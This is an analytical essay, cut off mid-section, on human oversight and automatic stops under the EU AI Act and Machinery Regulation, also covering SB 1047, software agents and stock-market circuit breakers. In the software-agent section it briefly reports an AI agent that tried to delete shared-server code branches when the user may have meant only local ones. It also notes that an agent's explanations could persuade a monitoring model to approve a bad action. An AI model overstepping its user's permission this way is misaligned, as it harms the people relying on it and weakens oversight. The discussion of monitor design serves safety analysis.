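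Standards for AI systems are hard to write. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) lists stochastic behaviour, dependence on data and immature evaluation methods among the reasons. But a command that blocks a model's access to the payment system can be ordinary software, separate from the model. Engineers could test that command and set a failure rate for it even if they can't predict the model's errors.

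The human part is harder to grade. Suppose an overseer notices nine out of ten serious malfunctions in time, decides to stop the system in nine out of ten of those cases, and has a button that works 99.99% of the time. The overseer will then stop the system in about 81% of serious malfunctions. A perfect button would raise that by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Better alerts, or more time for the overseer to watch the system, would probably help more.

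#### What counts as a safe state

Cutting the power makes many machines safe, though not, for example, those holding suspended loads. For many AI systems, stopping is not a safe default. A guide by AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives two examples: an automatic system for granting aid and a smart insulin pump. Stopping the aid system prevents wrong decisions, but it can also leave people without money they need. A patient whose pump stops delivering insulin may become seriously ill.

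The provider therefore has to decide what should continue after the stop. The aid system might pass its applications to caseworkers and keep making payments it has already approved. The pump might return to a fixed dose set by a doctor. In both cases the model stops making decisions while the service continues. This takes as much planning as keeping a vacuum gripper powered after an emergency stop. The fallback also has to be available, and it won't be if the agency has dismissed its caseworkers.

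#### Failure

A machine stops when its light curtain loses power, and a robot arm with an enabling switch stops when the technician lets go of the switch. The AI Act's general requirement is resilience to errors and faults, which a provider could meet in some cases by keeping the system running. Nothing in Article 14 expressly requires the system to pause if the overseer's screen goes blank or the overseer goes home. A deployer who lets the system run unwatched may be breaching its duties under Article 26, but the breach does not itself stop the software.

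### Whether the Act requires automatic stops

Article 9(5) of the AI Act sets an order of measures similar to the one in machinery law, so the Act does not rely only on people. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, they must then add mitigation and control measures for risks they cannot eliminate. They must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

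Human oversight appears to belong mostly to the second step. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, describes it as an external risk control that providers must verify within their risk management. In machinery law, that step consists largely of guards and automatic stops, and the rules describe what they must do. The AI Act describes the human-operated stop more specifically than its other controls on a running system.

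The Act permits automatic stops. Article 15 says robustness "may" be achieved through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". Recital 75 gives the example of a mechanism, close to a protective stop, that safely interrupts a system when it detects certain anomalies or when the system operates outside predetermined boundaries. But recitals explain a law without creating duties of their own.

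Recital 73 goes a little further, stating that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee built-in operational constraints that the system cannot override. VDE says providers "must" build in such constraints, which is stronger than the recital and has no direct counterpart in Article 14.

An automatic stop can still be necessary in a particular case. Suppose an AI system controls the amount of chlorine added to drinking water, and an error could raise the dose to a dangerous level in two minutes. The operator watches several plants and usually needs five minutes to respond. The provider can't eliminate the errors through design, but could cheaply fit a sensor that shuts off the dosing pump at a fixed limit. Under Article 9(5), the risk left after all the measures must be acceptable. The provider would probably struggle to justify leaving out the sensor and relying on the operator.

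The Act would then effectively require an automatic stop, although it does not name one. This duty would be harder to enforce than its machinery equivalent. A factory inspector can open an interlocked gate and see whether the machine stops. An inspector at the water company would have to examine the provider's estimates of how quickly the dose can rise and how quickly operators respond, and might have to argue about what level of risk is acceptable. For harms to fundamental rights, such as biased rejections, the parties may not even agree on how to measure the risk.

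The 2026 amendment to the Act left Articles 9, 14, 15 and 26 unchanged, according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But it revised the definition of a safety component, which now includes a component intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety. A neural network that detects people and stops a robot fits this definition. The definition determines which systems the rules cover but does not specify how they must stop.

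### The draft standard on human oversight

JTC 21, the joint CEN and Cenelec committee on AI, is preparing a standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3. It began as part of a single draft that also covered logging and transparency, but the committee later gave each subject its own part. DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. By late October, the only harmonised standard published for high-risk AI concerned quality management.

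According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which lists the draft's contents, several clauses deal with gaps in Article 14:

- "Reaction timeframe" and "Overload and conflict" come under risk management.
- "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" has a clause of its own.
- Three categories of oversight measure cover retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring.
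- "Safe state transition" comes after clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs.

The committee has therefore recognised that people sometimes cannot intervene in time. The clause on infeasibility would be the natural place to require an automatic stop, but the draft's headings mention neither an automatic stop nor a reliability grade for stopping. The clauses on reaction time and infeasibility are each less than a page long, so they are unlikely to contain anything as detailed as the distance formulas for light curtains and robots.

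The draft's scope is also broad. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, in any sector. ISO 13855 can use a walking speed of 1.6 m/s because people in factories walk at fairly similar speeds, but no single reaction time would suit a recruiter, an air traffic controller and a doctor. A general standard could instead require each provider to measure how long its overseers need to react and compare that with how fast harm can develop. Separate standards for particular uses could then give numbers, much as robot standards do for machinery.

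The oversight standard may be published before the committee has dealt with all the criticism. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to let delayed AI standards skip their formal vote after a positive public enquiry. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary, and says that comments from the enquiry then go into the next version. If the oversight standard takes this route, a commenter who found the clause on safe states too vague might have to wait for the second edition. A provider could follow the first edition in the meantime, but would gain a presumption of conformity only once the Commission had cited it.

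International standards bodies are also working on how people take control of AI systems. According to iTeh Standards' *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, the specification ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers the time and cost of transferring control, and the uncertainty of both the system and the person taking over. A draft guide, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), extends that specification. Transferring control matters when an AI system runs a service such as a power grid, because simply interrupting it could cause a blackout.

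### Criticisms of Article 14

Even a well-written standard may not show whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between simple checklists, which may be ineffective, and experiments with overseers, which take a lot of resources because people oversee AI in so many settings. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have attended a course, while an experiment can measure whether they press the button.

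Such experiments must be much larger if an authority wants proof that overseers catch a higher share of errors. Suppose a provider secretly plants errors in the system's output and counts how many the overseers catch. To show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 90% of such errors, it needs 29 planted errors, all caught. To show with the same confidence that they catch at least 99%, it needs 299, again all caught. The results might not carry over to another deployer with a busier office, and overseers who know about the test will probably watch more closely. AESIA includes a "forced error" among its awareness measures, and the European draft has a clause on testing for automation bias, so some testing of people may become normal practice.

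A broader objection is that people are often unable to perform the oversight that policies assign to them. Ben Green (2022) reached this conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* after examining 41 such policies. He also argued that the policies can make flawed algorithms seem acceptable. He would require government agencies to justify using an algorithm and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. Article 14 requires more than keeping a person involved, because the provider must design for effective oversight. But on automation bias, it requires only that people be enabled to remain aware of it, and a tired overseer can know about the bias and still approve the next output.

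Human oversight can also shift blame onto the overseer. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person is blamed for a failure they had little control over. This could happen to an overseer with 40 screens and a stop button after an accident. Article 26 offers some protection, because a deployer that gave the overseer too little support or authority has breached its own duty. That protection depends on somebody investigating the working conditions as well as the overseer's last decision.

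These criticisms apply most strongly where harm develops fast or where errors are rare. In some of the 1980s robot experiments, people knew that the arm would misbehave, but someone who has watched an AI system make 10,000 correct decisions has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

### Arguments for keeping a person

Defenders of oversight can point out that many harms the AI Act covers don't trigger any sensor. A system that ranks job applicants may penalise people who took time off to care for a relative. Nothing breaks, and the accuracy figures may look good if the system reproduces recruiters' past decisions. A recruiter might see that the pattern is unfair and stop the system.

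This argument is a stronger case for human judgement than for constant watching. A recruiter who sees one application at a time may not notice the pattern either, while software that compares rejection rates could find it in a day. The software could also raise an alert and even pause the rejections, but a person would still have to decide whether the difference is unfair, perhaps by asking whether the job requires uninterrupted experience.

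AESIA also argues that organisations may hand work to AI for efficiency but should always keep a human component, partly to make responsibility easier to manage. It accepts that people often cannot, or should not, intervene in every decision, and calls for stricter checks and governance where people can exercise less oversight. This would support automatic safeguards in fast systems, although the guide is not binding.

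AESIA's insulin example shows how the two approaches can fit together. A physical fault in the device gives a false blood reading, the AI system proposes the wrong dose, no doctor reviews it and the patient injects it. The guide presents this as a case for human oversight. A doctor might well notice an unusual dose, but can't review every reading as it arrives. A second sensor or a fixed maximum dose could prevent some of these errors before a doctor sees them. A doctor would still be needed to catch a dose that is within the limit but wrong for that patient.

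People also need someone who can reconsider a decision about them. A person refused a loan may have information the system lacks, such as proof that an old debt belonged to someone else. A loan officer with the power to override or reverse the output can act on that information. Stopping the whole system would be excessive, and an automatic stop would not have triggered, because the system worked as designed. But the power to override is of little use if the officer can't understand why the system refused the loan. The legal scholar Griesel (2024) discusses explainable AI, meaning methods that make a system's reasoning easier to understand, as a tool to support oversight.

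### A shutdown duty in California's vetoed bill

California nearly adopted a different kind of shutdown duty in Senate Bill 1047, which its legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the following month. The bill covered very large AI models, mainly those whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant halting the training and every copy of the model the developer controlled. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to shut down the resources a customer was using.

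The bill was more specific than Article 14 about what had to stop. It also required developers to describe in advance the conditions for ordering a shutdown, and to take account of possible disruption to critical infrastructure. The company would still have decided whether to order one, and the bill did not define "promptly" in minutes or hours. A shutdown could not have stopped copies that other people had downloaded and were running on their own computers. California's later law on large AI models, Senate Bill 53 of 2025, relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports and contains no comparable shutdown duty.

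## Remote supervisors and the transfer of AI Act rules into machinery law

Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation already provides for a human overseer, the remote supervisor of driverless machines, whose powers are much narrower than those of an overseer under Article 14 of the AI Act. A 2026 amendment obliges the European Commission to bring the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, into Annex III, so the annex will soon have to cover both kinds of oversight.

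### What a remote supervisor may do

The rules apply to "autonomous mobile machinery", such as a driverless loader that carries gravel across a quarry. Such a machine has a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. The supervisor may sit in an office several kilometres away. Section 3.1.1 describes the supervisory function as "remote non permanent surveillance", so nobody has to watch the loader constantly.

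Under section 3.2.4, the supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position and state. A supervisor who sees the loader waiting behind a parked van can't steer it around the van. Someone who guides the loader by remote control counts as a driver and is subject to different rules.

The equipment must accept the supervisor's orders only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or on a screen, and while the protective devices are working. This condition makes sense for starting the loader, but read literally, it would also prevent a supervisor whose camera has just failed from sending a stop command. The harm is probably limited, because the machine must be unable to operate when the supervisory function is not active. A designer can therefore make the loader stop automatically when the picture is lost.

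The machine must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that require intervention, including impending ones. Alerts suit dangers that develop slowly, such as rain softening the edge of a quarry road. At 5 m/s, the loader would travel 50 metres if the supervisor took 10 seconds to read an alert, look at the picture and press stop.

The delay grows with the number of machines one person supervises. Suppose each machine raises three alerts at random times in an eight-hour shift, and each alert takes two minutes to deal with. With 10 machines, the supervisor is busy for one hour of the shift, so a new alert has about a one in eight chance of waiting. With 30 machines, the chance is about three in eight. Annex III sets no limit on the number of machines per supervisor.

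Section 3.3 therefore requires the machine's control system to perform the safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor has ordered an action. If the supervisor presses start while a worker is standing in front of the loader, the loader must not drive into the worker. Section 3.3.3 gives the manufacturer two ways to protect people, and the risk assessment determines whether one is enough or the machine needs both:

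- The machine works in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around its edge.
- The machine carries devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby.

Close supervision is not a third way. As with the emergency stop, the law treats the person as an addition to automatic protection.

People near the driverless loader may have less control over it than people near a factory robot have over the robot. Section 3.3.3 exempts the travelling function from section 1.2.4, which contains the emergency stop rule. It instead requires braking devices for the driver, but this loader has no driver. Neither section 3.2.4 nor section 3.3.3 expressly requires a button that bystanders can use to stop the loader travelling, although the manufacturer's risk assessment may show that one is needed.

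The Commission's official guide to the Regulation could clear up some of these points, though it will not be binding. The Commission planned to have it ready by 20 January 2027 (European Commission, 2025). In April 2026, the experts drafting it still had to deal with autonomous mobile machinery and planned to finish their work on overhead power lines first (Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, 2026).

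### When the connection fails

Remote supervision and remote control both depend on a data link. Section 1.2.6 of Annex III requires that neither the loss nor the return of a network connection lead to a hazardous situation. Under section 3.3.3, a machine that a driver controls remotely must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. A validation signal is a regular message confirming that the link still works.

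Suppose a driver is steering the quarry loader by radio at 5 m/s. The loader reacts in 0.1 seconds, brakes at 2.5 m/s² and waits up to 0.5 seconds for a validation signal. These figures are illustrative.

1. The radio link fails. The loader keeps following the last command and travels 2.5 metres before the time limit runs out.
2. The control system orders a stop. The loader covers another 0.5 metres before the brakes act.
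3. Braking takes 2 seconds and 5 metres, so the loader has travelled 8 metres since the link failed.
4. The link returns. The loader must not start unexpectedly, so it waits for the driver's command.

The distance depends heavily on the time limit, which Annex III leaves to the manufacturer. The last column of the table assumes that a worker was standing 12 metres ahead when the link failed.

| Time limit | Distance travelled after the link fails | Result for the worker |
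|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 8 m | The loader stops 4 m away |
| 1 s | 10.5 m | The loader stops 1.5 m away |
| 2 s | 15.5 m | The loader hits the worker at about 4 m/s |

A shorter limit causes more unwanted stops. If the link drops out 20 times a shift, for between 0.5 and 1 second each time, a 0.5-second limit stops the loader 20 times and a 1-second limit never stops it. The manufacturer can also reduce the speed. At 2.5 m/s, a loader with a 1-second limit travels only 4 metres.

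If the loader is driving autonomously instead, its own sensors still work without the link, so it detects the worker and stops in 5.5 metres. The lost connection has not made the worker less safe. But the loader has to stop even if nobody is in its way, because it may not operate without an active supervisory function.

A loader that stops in a blind bend could be hit by a truck. Section 3.2.4 makes no exception for driving on to a safer place, while section 1.2.6 requires that a lost connection not create a hazard. A designer could have the loader pull over before it stops, much as a humanoid robot might sit down before cutting its power. It is unclear whether driving those last few metres would count as operating without supervision.

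Attackers can also use the link to get into the machine. Remote-controlled machines must respond only to signals from the intended control units, and section 1.1.9 requires protection against corruption of the software and data that keep a machine compliant. CEN and Cenelec aimed to publish EN 50742, a standard on this, in October 2026, according to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

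### What the 2026 amendment changed

Annex I of the AI Act lists European product laws in two sections. For products under Section A laws, the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. For products under Section B laws, the requirements take effect only once lawmakers or the Commission have written them into the product law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

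Only a few parts of the AI Act still apply directly to a high-risk AI system in a machine: the rule that classifies it as high-risk, a new article on testing in real-world conditions, and the Act's closing provisions. Article 14 is not among them, so the maker of a loader that uses a neural network to detect people has no direct duty under the Act to provide for human oversight.

In return, the Commission must add requirements for such systems to Annex III. It will do this through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission adopts under a power that the European Parliament and the Council of the EU have given it. The new requirements must ensure that the relevant parts of two groups of AI Act rules "are reflected":

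- Chapter III, Section 2, which covers risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, among other things.
- Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73, on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. The words "relevant" and "reflected" leave the Commission some freedom to adapt Article 14 to machines, but it could hardly omit human oversight altogether.

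The timetable is tight because Parliament and Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by another two. To leave time for that, the Commission would have to adopt the act by about the start of April 2028. A manufacturer that waited for the final text would then have four months to change its designs. If the Commission misses the deadline, nothing in the amendment would apply Article 14 to machines directly.

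The amendment also leaves out Article 26 of the AI Act, on the deployer's duties. The omission is understandable, because Annex III governs how manufacturers build machines, not how employers use them. But it could leave a gap in the transferred oversight rules. The loader's manufacturer may have to provide a good stop command, while nothing in those rules would prevent the quarry company from assigning 60 loaders to one supervisor.

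Other laws can fill part of this gap. European employers already have duties under the directive on work equipment. Article 5 of the Machinery Regulation also lets member states set requirements to protect people who use machines, as long as these do not allow modifications that conflict with the Regulation. A country could therefore limit how many driverless machines one person supervises, though the rules might differ between countries.

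The AI Act lets a provider keep selling an unchanged type of high-risk system after the new rules start to apply. The amendment has no similar provision for machine models already on sale when the AI requirements that the Commission will add to Annex III take effect. Unless the delegated act includes a transitional rule, a loader model launched in 2027 might have to meet those requirements from August 2028.

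### Relying on AI Act standards in the meantime

Manufacturers will probably need AI standards before any exist under the Machinery Regulation. A new Article 20(10) lets them use standards written for the AI Act. If a high-risk AI system in a machine complies with a standard the Commission has cited under the AI Act, authorities must presume it meets the requirements of the Machinery Regulation's Annex III "as regards high-risk AI systems". The same applies to common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can adopt itself. The arrangement ends once the Commission has cited standards or adopted specifications for high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation.

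For example, if the Commission cites the European standard on human oversight now in draft, the manufacturer could use it to show that the loader's supervisory function meets the AI requirements of Annex III. The presumption would not cover the rest of the Annex, so the manufacturer would still have to show that the loader stops in time and doesn't tip over.

The presumption has little practical effect for now. Until the delegated act applies, Annex III has no requirements written specifically for high-risk AI, although it already has some for machines with self-evolving behaviour. Most of the AI Act standards are also unfinished.

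Manufacturers that hold type-examination certificates under the old Machinery Directive may at least avoid repeating the whole assessment. The European Commission told its expert group in April that a notified body can issue a supplementary certificate covering only the new requirements on AI, cybersecurity or both. The Commission was discussing requirements already in the Regulation, but the same approach seems suitable for later ones.

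### Support and opposition

The move had strong political support from Germany. Bracy reports in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* that Chancellor Friedrich Merz had promised German chief executives that he would try to exempt industrial AI from the Act where possible. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, reported that the amendment on machinery came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. Its note took no position on whether the change was good.

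#### Savings for manufacturers

In *AI omnibus* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, an association of technology companies, welcomed the end of double conformity assessment, in which a manufacturer has to show compliance under both laws. It estimated, based on a 2025 study for the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, that a typical small or medium-sized company would save up to €600,000 in the first year.

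That figure is an upper limit, and the real saving depends on the delegated act. If Annex III requires the same logs, quality management and incident reports as the AI Act, manufacturers will still pay for them and would save mainly by going through one assessment instead of two. Opponents can also point out that the AI Act already let manufacturers combine their risk and quality management for both laws. Nobody knows how well that would have worked, because the rules never applied to machines.

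#### The trade unions' objections

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), writing in Social Europe, argues that workers have lost directly applicable safeguards in exchange for rules that do not yet exist. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI system should brake when a collision is imminent. A colleague steps out from behind boxes, the system doesn't recognise him and the driver has to brake at the last moment. No record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault.

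industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, warned Parliament's negotiator before the deal that excluding machinery would fragment the safety rules without simplifying them. After the deal, industriAll Europe called the result a "major regulatory gap". It sees a longer trend, since the negotiations on the Machinery Regulation in 2023 had already cut the number of machinery categories that always need an outside assessment from 25 to six.

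This criticism overstates the gap before August 2028. The same amendment postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for all products to that date, so workers would have had to wait until then even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The original date was August 2027, so the postponement delayed these protections by a year. Workers face a more serious risk after August 2028 if the delegated act is late or weaker than the AI Act.

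Both unions also feared a narrower definition of a safety component. The amended definition covers components meant to reduce risks and those whose failure endangers people or property. ETUC's forklift brake fits both descriptions. But according to a recital, systems meant solely to assist users do not perform a safety function. A manufacturer might therefore try to sell the same camera as "driver assistance", though the definition could still cover it if its failure endangers people.

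EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, takes a position between the two sides in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). It concludes that lawmakers meant to reorganise the duties, not remove them, and that the amendment's effect depends on what the delegated acts contain. This seems the best reading of the amendment.

ETUC wrote in August that the Commission had launched a proposal for the delegated act. The Commission does not appear to have published a draft or opened a consultation by early December 2026. ETUC wants a timetable with milestones, a role for unions and safety experts, and an explanation of how each safeguard will be transferred into machinery law.

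### Two rules on monitoring that conflict

Annex III already has a rule about people who watch machines. Section 1.1.6 requires manufacturers to reduce an operator's fatigue and stress to the minimum possible, and the principles they must take into account include "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" (point (e)). Article 14 of the AI Act, by contrast, requires providers to enable people to monitor a system and notice when it behaves unexpectedly.

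The two rules do not strictly contradict each other, because Article 14 does not require continuous watching and section 1.1.6 does not prohibit every long task. But the easiest way to comply with a copied Article 14 would be to put a supervisor in front of a screen for eight hours, which designers should avoid under point (e). The borrowed standards would not solve this, because a manufacturer that chose continuous monitoring from the draft standard on human oversight would still have to comply with section 1.1.6.

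It is also uncertain whether point (e) protects remote supervisors. It applies to operators, whom Annex III defines as people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine, and this list does not include supervising. The Annex calls a driver "an operator" but a supervisor only "a person". A supervisor who starts a loader or sends it to a safe position is arguably operating or moving it, but one who only watches may not be doing either.

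Article 14 also conflicts with the rules on safety functions, because it provides for an overseer who can override or reverse an AI system's output. If the output is "person ahead, stop", an override could mean driving on. Section 3.3 rules this out for autonomous mobile machines, which must perform their safety functions whatever the supervisor orders. Copying the override power into Annex III without limits would let the supervisor remotely bypass a safeguard.

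### Possible ways to reconcile them

The options below are analysis and do not come from an official text. Each would keep some form of human oversight while leaving the immediate protection of people to the machine.

#### Supervision by alert

The Commission could extend the model in section 3.2.4 to other machines. The machine would monitor itself and alert a supervisor when something was wrong, and the supervisor would need enough information to decide what to do. This model fits both point (e) and Article 14, because the supervisor can understand and stop the machine without watching it constantly.

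Its main weakness is errors that trigger no alert, such as when a neural network misclassifies a crouching worker as a pile of gravel. Extra sensors would catch only some of these errors.

#### Regular checks

A person could also monitor the system's performance over days and weeks instead of watching it live. For example, someone could push a dummy in dark clothing past the loader 10 times at the start of each shift. If a software update has made the loader miss one in ten people in dark clothing, these tests have about a 65% chance of revealing the problem on the first shift and about a 96% chance within three shifts. A supervisor watching a screen might have no chance to notice the problem all week, because nobody might walk in front of the loader.

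Section 1.1.2 already requires machines to be designed so that users can test their safety functions where applicable. The delegated act could also require the manufacturer to specify these tests, how often to run them and after how many failures the machine should be taken out of service. Such tests find lasting faults, but they would not protect the first worker whom the loader fails to detect after an update.

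#### Overriding only towards safety

The delegated act could let people override an AI safety function only in ways that reduce risk. A supervisor could stop a loader that had classified the way as clear, but could not make it drive on if it had detected someone. This would preserve most of Article 14's protection against dangers the designer did not foresee.

The rule would cause difficulties when the system detects a person who isn't there. A loader might stay stopped because it mistakes a hanging sheet of plastic for a person. Someone would then have to remove the plastic or use a special mode like those that section 1.2.5 allows. Both take time, and frequent false detections would give people a reason to find a way around the rule.

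#### Oversight as a backup

The Commission could also extend the backup rule for emergency stops to human oversight. This would stop a manufacturer from justifying a weak detector by pointing to an attentive supervisor. It would probably matter more than the exact wording on monitoring, because it would remove the main reason for making someone watch a screen all day.

Unions might worry that manufacturers would treat a backup as unimportant. industriAll Europe wants human oversight to stay central as humanoid robots enter workplaces, and workers to keep meaningful control over decisions that affect their work. A backup rule is compatible with that if the other duties remain strict. An emergency stop is also a backup, and manufacturers must keep it working at all times. But the new machinery rules would have to be explicit about human oversight. A government summary on the Northern Ireland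 Assembly's website lists key AI Act obligations that the rules must reflect, from data governance to incident reporting, and doesn't mention human oversight.

Supervisors will still have to watch continuously at times, for example while moving a damaged loader to a safe position. For such tasks, the delegated act or a standard could set a maximum duration and require breaks or a second supervisor. Point (e) does not define "lengthy", and a limit that suits a slow loader in an empty quarry may be too long for a robot working among people.

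## Automatic stops for AI systems that have no moving parts

Software that ranks job applicants can't crush anyone, but it can reject hundreds of people before a supervisor notices a fault. A protective stop on a machine depends on five conditions, which also help to show where an automatic stop could work for software:

1. A measurable sign of danger, such as the distance between a person and a robot.
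2. A known stopping time, so that the stop comes early enough.
3. A known safe state, such as an arm standing still with its brakes closed.
4. A detector independent of the controller, so that one fault cannot both cause the danger and prevent the stop.
5. A tested failure rate, such as a performance level.

This list is based on the machinery rules but does not appear in them. The table applies it to three systems, starting with a robot controlled by a neural network.

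| Condition | Robot with a learned controller | Software agent | Applicant scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of danger | Yes, for people coming too close | For some actions | Mainly for sudden faults |
| Stopping time | Yes, if measured for the worst case | For blocked actions, not for work already started | Yes, if decisions wait for a check |
| Safe state | Usually | Often not | Only if staff can take over |
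| Independent detector | Yes, with a scanner | Partly | Rarely |
| Failure rate | Yes, with a scanner | Varies greatly between tests | No |

### A robot run by a learned controller

Suppose a neural network controls the box-stacking arm by turning camera images directly into movements. Nobody can list all those movements in advance, but the laser scanner works without such a list. It measures where people are and stops the arm if someone comes too close, whatever movement the network outputs. The braking distance is also known if the integrator measures it at the highest speed and heaviest load the network can command. Robots that fall when they lose power still lack a simple safe state.

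Engineers sometimes call this arrangement a safety cage. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it to a network that estimates the charge left in a car battery. A simple monitor without AI blocks any estimate outside a safe range, so the strictest safety requirements can apply to the monitor. But if the monitor can't intervene in every type of network failure, the network itself still has to meet some of the safety requirements.

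A scanner doesn't pass that test for every danger. A learned controller might let go of a box in mid-swing, which a conventional program would normally do only by mistake. A box released at 2 m/s from a height of one metre lands about 90 cm away, beyond the 64 cm separation distance in the earlier scanner example. A solid fence would stop the box, and a separate speed limit of 1 m/s would halve that distance.

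If the integrator replaces the scanner with a second neural network that looks for people, the failure rate is no longer known. The second network may not be independent of the first either, for example if both use the same camera.

### A software agent that acts on computer systems

A software agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by running commands, changing files and using online services. Some dangerous actions, such as deleting a customer database, are easy to recognise, but whether others are dangerous depends on what the user wanted. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code. The agent tried to delete the copies on the shared server, when the user may have meant only those on their own computer. The same command could be harmless in another session, so a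 detector has to check whether the user permitted the action as well as what the action does.

The stopping time can be zero if software checks each action before it runs. This works like guard locking on a machine, where the gate stays shut until the danger has ended. Spending is harder to stop in time, because the figures may arrive late. If an agent rents computers for €20 a minute and the billing data are 15 minutes old, the agent can overshoot its limit by €300:

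overshoot = spending rate × delay

This is the same calculation as *K* × *T* in the distance formula. Fifty such agents on one account could overshoot by €15,000, so the company would have to set the limit that much lower.

The comparison with machinery is weakest on the safe state. An agent that stops while moving customer records may leave half of them in each database. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that saved instructions and changed settings can affect other programs after an agent has stopped, and that stopping it could trigger further activity. Its proposed shutdown controller keeps records of related work, cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules and revokes access. The agents must not be able to alter those records. If the records are incomplete, the shutdown may interrupt unrelated work. The controller can also stop only activity that the operator still controls.

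An agent that has not yet acted is easier to stop. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes a diagnosis agent whose supervisor software takes no action when data is missing or conflicting, gives a short explanation and calls a person. But *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of how developers validate agents, finds that the field still lacks a unified specification for safe stops.

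An automatic stop can be more or less independent of the agent it monitors. Anthropic's detector receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve a bad action. But the detector is also a Claude model, so it may make some of the same mistakes as the agent. A spending limit enforced by ordinary software is more independent.

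### A system that scores job or benefit applicants

A simple automatic stop could catch a sudden fault in the supermarket chain's ranking system, which handles 300 applications a day. Suppose the system normally rejects half of them, in no particular order. A rule that stops it after seven rejections in a row would cause a false stop about once a day. Requiring 20 in a row would reduce this to about once in 19 years, and if an update made the system reject everyone, the rule would still stop it within 20 applications.

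Bias against a small group takes much longer to detect. Suppose 15 applicants a day have taken time off to care for a relative, and an update raises their rejection rate from the normal 50%. The table is based on a single statistical check with a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting the change.

| New rejection rate | Applications needed | Time | Extra rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
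| 60% | About 320 | 3 weeks | 32 |
| 55% | About 1,300 | 12 weeks | 65 |

The smaller bias harms twice as many people before the check can detect it. The employer could hold back every rejection until the check is complete, but few applicants can wait 12 weeks for an answer.

The check also needs information the employer may not have, such as which applicants took time off. The employer can't find out how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. If the check compares the system's scores with recruiters' past decisions, and the system learned from those decisions, the check has the same bias it is supposed to detect.

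*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes a safe stop for AI systems that make consequential decisions in areas including recruitment and welfare. An independent monitor checks each proposed action, a gate blocks any that exceed the system's authority, and restarting requires approval from an accountable person. The proposal is conceptual, with no working version, test data or measured delay. Ahn also points out that repeated decisions can reinforce themselves. If a school gives less help to students who a model predicts will do badly, their poor results seem to confirm the prediction, and the measured error rate may stay low.

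### Trading halts on stock exchanges

Stock exchanges have decades of experience with automatic stops that protect people from something other than physical injury. American exchanges introduced market-wide halts, known as circuit breakers, after the crash of October 1987. The current thresholds, from the official investor guide *stock market circuit breakers*, apply to the fall in the S&P 500 share index since the previous day's close:

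| Fall | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | Halt for the rest of the day | Halt for the rest of the day |

Regulators took several attempts to set these numbers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recounts the history in its 2022 order, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing*. The early thresholds were fixed numbers of points on the Dow Jones index. In October 1997, a fall of only 4.5% reached the first threshold and halted trading for 30 minutes, after which prices fell further and reached the second. The exchanges then proposed wider limits because of concern that early halts might spark panic selling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*. The new first threshold was 10%.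 In May 2010 the market fell 9% and rebounded without triggering a halt, and in 2012 the SEC approved the present, lower thresholds.

#### March 2020

The 7% threshold halted trading on four days in March 2020. All 9,000-plus stocks stopped trading in time. About 5,000 trades in options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price, still went through after the halts began. The exchanges cancelled those trades, a remedy that has no equivalent when a robot cell stops too late.

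The SEC concluded that the halts had worked as designed. It could not tell from the evidence whether they had calmed the market, but it saw no sign that they had done harm.

#### China in January 2016

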